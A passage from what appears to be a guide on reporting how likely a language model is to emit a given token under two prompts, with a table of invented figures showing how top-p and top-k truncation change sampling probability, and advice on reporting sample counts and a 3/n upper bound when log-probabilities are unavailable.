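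Here is how such a report might look for the two-prompt example, with invented figures for a model that has 128,000 tokens and answers without reasoning, at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.99:

| | After prompt A | After prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw probability | $10^{-9}$ | $10^{-5}$ |
| Rank | 95,000 | 2,500 |
| Total probability of more likely tokens | over 0.9999 | 0.985 |
| In the allowed set | no | yes |
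| Kept mass | 0.993 | 0.990 |
| Sampling probability | 0 | $1.01 \times 10^{-5}$ |

The raw log-ratio is 9.2 nats. In use, the token never appears after prompt A and appears about once in 99,000 responses after prompt B. If top-k were also set to 50, the token would never appear after either prompt.

For an output of several tokens, the report should give the raw and sampling probabilities of the whole output and identify any token that truncation removes. Most of these figures are unavailable for a commercial model that returns no log-probabilities. A tester can still report the number of samples after each prompt, the number of cases, and, when there are no cases, the upper limit of $3/n$.
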